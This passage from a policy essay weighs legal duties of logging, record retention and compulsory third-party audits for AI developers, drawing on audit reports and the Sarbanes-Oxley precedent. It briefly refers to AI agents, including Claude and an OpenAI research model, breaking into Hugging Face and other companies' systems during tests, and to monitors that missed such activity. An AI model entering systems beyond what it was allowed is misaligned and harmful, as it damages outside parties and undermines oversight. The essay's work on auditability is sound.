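There is little doubt that the break-ins of 2026 harmed outsiders, since Hugging Face and the companies that Claude entered had no part in the tests. Such incidents also harm developers. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" because of the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI has its own reasons to prevent another.

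Developers' own reasons to invest in logging and monitoring may not be enough. Suppose better logging and monitoring would cost a developer $3 million a year and prevent $10 million of damage, of which only $2 million would fall on the developer. The spending would be worthwhile for society, but the developer would save money by not doing it. That would change if victims could reliably recover the other $8 million in court, but to win they would need the evidence that the developer didn't keep.

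A legal duty of auditability should depend on what a system can do to other people, because some uses of AI pose little risk to anyone else. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model might screen job applicants or draft emails, and that perhaps only the screening needs an outside evaluation.

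The claim that the developer holds the evidence is most accurate for internal tests, because after release deployers, banks and cloud hosts also have records. Requiring developers to publish reports doesn't solve the problem. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check.

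Voluntary access has recently expanded. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI. But Anthropic cancelled one of METR's checks partway through and removed most of the key evidence from METR's November report. The underlying problem, according to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who founded an institute that promotes AI audits, is that "there's no one forcing [AI companies] to work with third-party experts" (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*).

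The premise about missing evidence is the hardest to dispute. Investigators can sometimes fill a gap, as METR did when it estimated the times of agents' actions, but they can't reconstruct an agent's lost reasoning. If legislators pass a logging rule in 2027 and add a right of access in 2029, auditors will have two years of records to read. If legislators grant access first, auditors in 2027 will have only the records the company happened to keep. The four premises therefore support a duty to make and keep records more strongly than they support compulsory audits.

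### Sparing careful companies a competitive cost

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models lasted less than three months because competitors didn't adopt it and important customers objected. A law applying to all developers could have removed much of Anthropic's competitive disadvantage.

Suppose two developers sell to banks, and each expects to gain $20 million from keeping records, through faster repairs and fewer thefts. If only one keeps records, it loses $50 million of business to the other and ends up $30 million worse off. If a common rule makes both keep them, each loses only $5 million, from customers who stop using AI for sensitive work, and ends up $15 million better off.

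Outside scrutiny faces a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues warn that if embedded assessments stay voluntary, well-intentioned developers will take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid. Customers can't always correct this by demanding audits. Brundage and colleagues observe that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., don't prioritise selling to businesses or even releasing a model, so they have few customers who could insist on an audit.

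A common rule binds only the companies it covers, and a bank that dislikes it might switch to a foreign model. A large developer may also welcome a rule because its smaller rivals would struggle to comply, so its support is weak evidence that the rule is good.

### Companies may write less down

Records can hurt the company that keeps them. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. After a ruling like that, a developer's lawyers might tell engineers to discuss problems by phone instead of writing "the monitor missed this for three weeks".

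This objection is serious for documents that people write, but less so for automatic logs. A law can list the fields that software must record for each tool call, and the software will record them whether or not the result is embarrassing. A law can't make engineers write candidly, but it can reduce the legal risk of doing so. American law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, while leaving the underlying facts available to the courts. An AI law could give the same protection to a developer's analysis of what went wrong, while leaving the developer's logs available as evidence.

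The law also has to make keeping a log cheaper than losing it. Suppose a developer faces a $10 million claim and is at fault half the time. With a complete log, it loses whenever it is at fault, at an average cost of $5 million. Without one, victims can prove only 40% of the valid claims, and the average cost falls to $2 million. Now suppose the court presumes fault whenever a required log is missing, and victims then win 80% of all cases. Going without the log costs $8 million on average, so the developer does better to keep it. (The presumption would sometimes punish an honest company whose log was lost in a fire, so the company needs a chance to rebut it.)

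### Rules may age badly, and audits may become routine

Brundage and colleagues note that traditional standards take years to change, while AI capabilities change within months. A law that specified today's log format could require companies to maintain it long after agents had begun to work differently. The SEC did not relax its requirement for write-once storage until 2023, which shows how long a technical requirement can last.

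Some proposals set general goals and leave the practices flexible. For example, a statute could require that an outsider be able to reconstruct every action an agent takes outside its test environment, and a standards body could revise the list of fields to be logged each year. But with this flexibility, companies can look for a lenient auditor. The draft European logging standard has a related weakness because it lets providers decide which events matter.

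Waiting for better technology is risky too. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed. It presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Basic logs suit that purpose because they would be useful even if legislators changed their minds about which risks matter.

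A company can also satisfy an audit requirement without becoming any safer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The civil-liberties group warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. A certificate based only on a check of paperwork might have that effect.

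There are partial remedies. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, with a list of everything left out. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. Neither remedy helps if the auditor doesn't know how to measure the risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the effective assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge. That is a good reason to be cautious about requiring certificates of safety, but it doesn't justify letting companies delete tool-call logs, because better auditors could read them later.

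### Small firms and open-weight models

Logging software costs roughly the same to design whether a company has 20 employees or 20,000, so a uniform rule would burden small firms most. State laws in the United States limit most of their duties to developers with revenue above $500 million. This spares start-ups, but a start-up's agent can break into a hospital's systems as easily as a large company's agent can. A better rule would start by requiring a short list of log fields for any agent that can affect outsiders, and would require outside audits only of large developers.

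A legal duty of auditability is harder to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. The developer can log its own training runs, internal tests and hosted service, but not what other people do with downloaded copies. A law that made developers responsible for logging every use would in practice ban them from publishing weights.

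The duty should therefore fall on whoever controls the running system. If the furniture importer downloads a model and runs its invoice agent on its own server, the importer should keep the log. The EU's AI Act already limits providers' and deployers' duty to keep logs to the logs under their own control. The developer could help by publishing agent software that keeps a good log by default. A logging rule can do little about criminals, who would switch the logging off.

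Open weights also make some investigations easier. An outsider with a copy of the model can re-run an incident years later without asking the developer for permission, as long as someone kept the prompts and tool replies.

### A mandate might end cooperation

METR's investigators at OpenAI got more than their agreement promised, including two further visits and a much better set of transcripts. If cooperation had been compulsory, OpenAI might have referred the investigators to its lawyers and supplied only the legal minimum. Staff might also speak less freely to someone whose report could lead to a fine.

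There is little direct evidence either way, because no AI developer has yet been through a compulsory audit of this kind. Other industries suggest that the two can coexist. Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing among the fields where outside inspectors already work on site. American aviation reduces the conflict by assigning investigation and enforcement to separate agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't fine anyone, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules.

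A law could set a minimum for what companies must give auditors and leave them free to offer more. But the minimum might become the norm, so that an auditor who used to ask for everything would receive a standard package. The minimum should therefore include the right to ask follow-up questions, because METR found several of its most important results by asking them.

### Financial auditing after Enron

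The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is the best-studied precedent for compulsory scrutiny of company records. Congress passed it after accounting scandals at Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telephone company. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a public company to assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts reliable. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to give an opinion on that assessment, though smaller companies are exempt. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors.

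Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents as regulators began to investigate. The Act also made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started. The later charge against Cruise followed the wording of this provision. Auditors must also keep their working papers, for five years under the Act and seven under the SEC's rules. Illinois's new AI audit law has no equivalent requirement.

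The criminal provision depends on intent, so it wouldn't cover a developer that routinely deletes transcripts every 30 days. Its deterrent effect is also hard to measure, because companies that successfully destroy evidence don't appear in the statistics.

Researchers know more about the audit rules. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit office, collected evidence on their benefits and costs.

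| Question | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Do auditors give early warning? | Of companies that later had to correct their accounts, 34% had received an adverse opinion on their controls; 66% had received a favourable one | The study looked only at companies whose accounts proved wrong |
| Do weak controls precede fraud? | In 36 of 127 fraud cases (28%), auditors had already reported a serious weakness | Many companies with weak controls commit no fraud |
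| Do exempt companies make more errors? | From 2014 to 2016, 2.5% of small exempt companies issued major corrections each year, against 2.7% of mid-sized audited ones; the rate was 4.0% for newly public exempt companies | The groups differ in age and size as well as in auditing |
| What does the extra audit cost? | Audit fees rose by a median of $219,000 (13%) when a company lost its exemption | The sample of 98 companies doesn't represent all public companies |

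So the audits give some warning, but they miss most of the companies whose accounts later prove unreliable. The comparison of error rates is inconclusive because young companies make more mistakes for many reasons, and the established small companies did about as well without the extra audit.

Small companies paid proportionally more. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported early GAO figures showing that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for the largest. Costs can also grow without a change in the rules. One company's audit committee member told GAO that its auditors spent 8,000 hours testing controls in 2024, up from 3,000 in 2012. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands, but PCAOB officials said the standard hadn't changed since 2007.

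Critics also blame the Act for discouraging companies from selling shares to the public. Reason's *Sarbanes-Oxley Promised To Protect Investors. It Ended Up Freezing Them Out* (2025) argues that it helped private equity grow at ordinary investors' expense. The evidence is less clear. Congress relaxed the rules for newly public companies in 2012, and GAO could not establish how this affected the number of companies going public. In PYMNTS's *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act’s Impact on Capital Markets*, Representative Ann Wagner, who had requested GAO's review, complains of duplicative audits, while Representative David Scott warns that weakening the Act would reduce investors' confidence.

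The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Financial auditors work from books that companies already had to keep, and they can ask a bank to confirm a balance, but an agent's internal test may leave no record with any third party. Accountants also broadly agree on what correct accounts look like, whereas Brundage and colleagues say there are no accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. An AI audit may also cost far more. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits on the Hugging Face transcripts alone, nearly twice the median fee increase that GAO found.

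The case for a mandate is stronger for AI in one respect, because developers have less reason to get audited voluntarily. Investors may accept a lower return from a company with audited controls, which gives the company a reason to pay for the audit itself. The people whom an AI developer's agents might harm often have no dealings with the developer, so they can't reward it for being audited as investors can.

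### Which instrument fixes which failure

Legislators have several ways to make AI systems more auditable. One, listed in the table, is to let courts draw an adverse inference, which is a presumption that missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it.

| Instrument | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules, such as a list of fields for every tool call | The company never made a usable record | Behaviour the list doesn't cover |
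| General duty backed by technical standards | The rules fall behind the technology | The company decides too much for itself |
| Liability with an adverse inference | The company deleted or withheld the record | Harm that no victim notices or can afford to sue over |
| Licensing | The company refuses to let anyone examine a model before release | Models that don't need a licence |
| Protected incident reporting | Staff conceal mistakes and near misses | Incidents nobody recognises |
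| Whistleblower protection | The company deceives its auditor | Problems that no employee knows about or dares to report |

One advantage of liability is that it already partly exists. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found the omission unreasonable because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that saved a few thousand dollars by not logging its agents' payments. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards therefore already carry some legal weight.

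But an adverse inference needs a clear rule about what the company should have kept. Rule 37(e) doesn't penalise routine deletion, so legislators who wanted it to trigger a presumption against the company would have to write that presumption into the AI law, together with a retention period.

Kierans and colleagues also propose linking certification to a cap on liability, as American law does for nuclear power. This would encourage companies to seek certification without requiring it. Brundage and colleagues are wary of such arrangements, because giving companies broad protection from liability in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They favour limited legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, since a small auditing firm might otherwise turn down the riskiest systems for fear that the developer would sue.

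Licensing gives a regulator the most leverage, but mistakes in licensing also do the most harm, because a slow or badly informed regulator could delay useful models for months. A licensing rule that did not cover internal use would not have applied to the research model that ran most of the Hugging Face attack.

In aviation, protected reporting lets American pilots report their own unintentional errors to NASA within ten days and usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A similar scheme for AI might have encouraged OpenAI's staff to tell someone outside the company about the message board in June. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) cautions that incident reports cover failures but not the ongoing operations that precede them.

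Whistleblowers can reveal a false or incomplete record, but they first have to recognise the problem, understand its legal significance and risk their careers. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* objects that California puts the burden on them to report specific dangers that haven't yet caused harm. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to insiders who expose material omissions, which would compensate them for some of that risk.

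Markets could create some of this pressure without a new duty. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Brundage predicts that insurers and investors may demand audits, and one specialist insurer has donated to Brundage's institute. But Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing it.

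### Who supports what

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments start by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy for fields such as health and defence. They describe a wider mandate as insurance against weak market pressure, but acknowledge that it could burden companies without a matching gain in safety. They don't endorse a particular version of the wider mandate.

Singer and colleagues support California's approach, under which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify their claims. They want the state to strengthen its system for assessing models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more critical, arguing that without compulsory outside verification, authorities may enforce the law only in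 fairly egregious cases. Since then, California has passed SB 813, which will let the state designate qualified verification organisations but does not require developers to hire one.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, licensed verifiers would assess large developers every six months. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that developers could pay these evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though Anthropic has promised to revise that wording. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was "viscerally angry" about the draft, and Charlie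 Bullock of LawAI objected to its lack of licensing.

Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed as a result.

Researchers who agree on the need for independent scrutiny still disagree about embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want developers to start hosting them now and improve the terms later. Kalkar and colleagues fear that this will normalize evaluation on the developer's terms, and that companies will control the people who assess them. The field is small enough to make this a realistic concern. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives developers' risk summaries. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic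 would see much that an outsider can't, but might hesitate to publish a finding that could lose them their access. A law could remove that threat by giving evaluators a right to stay for a fixed term, whatever they report.
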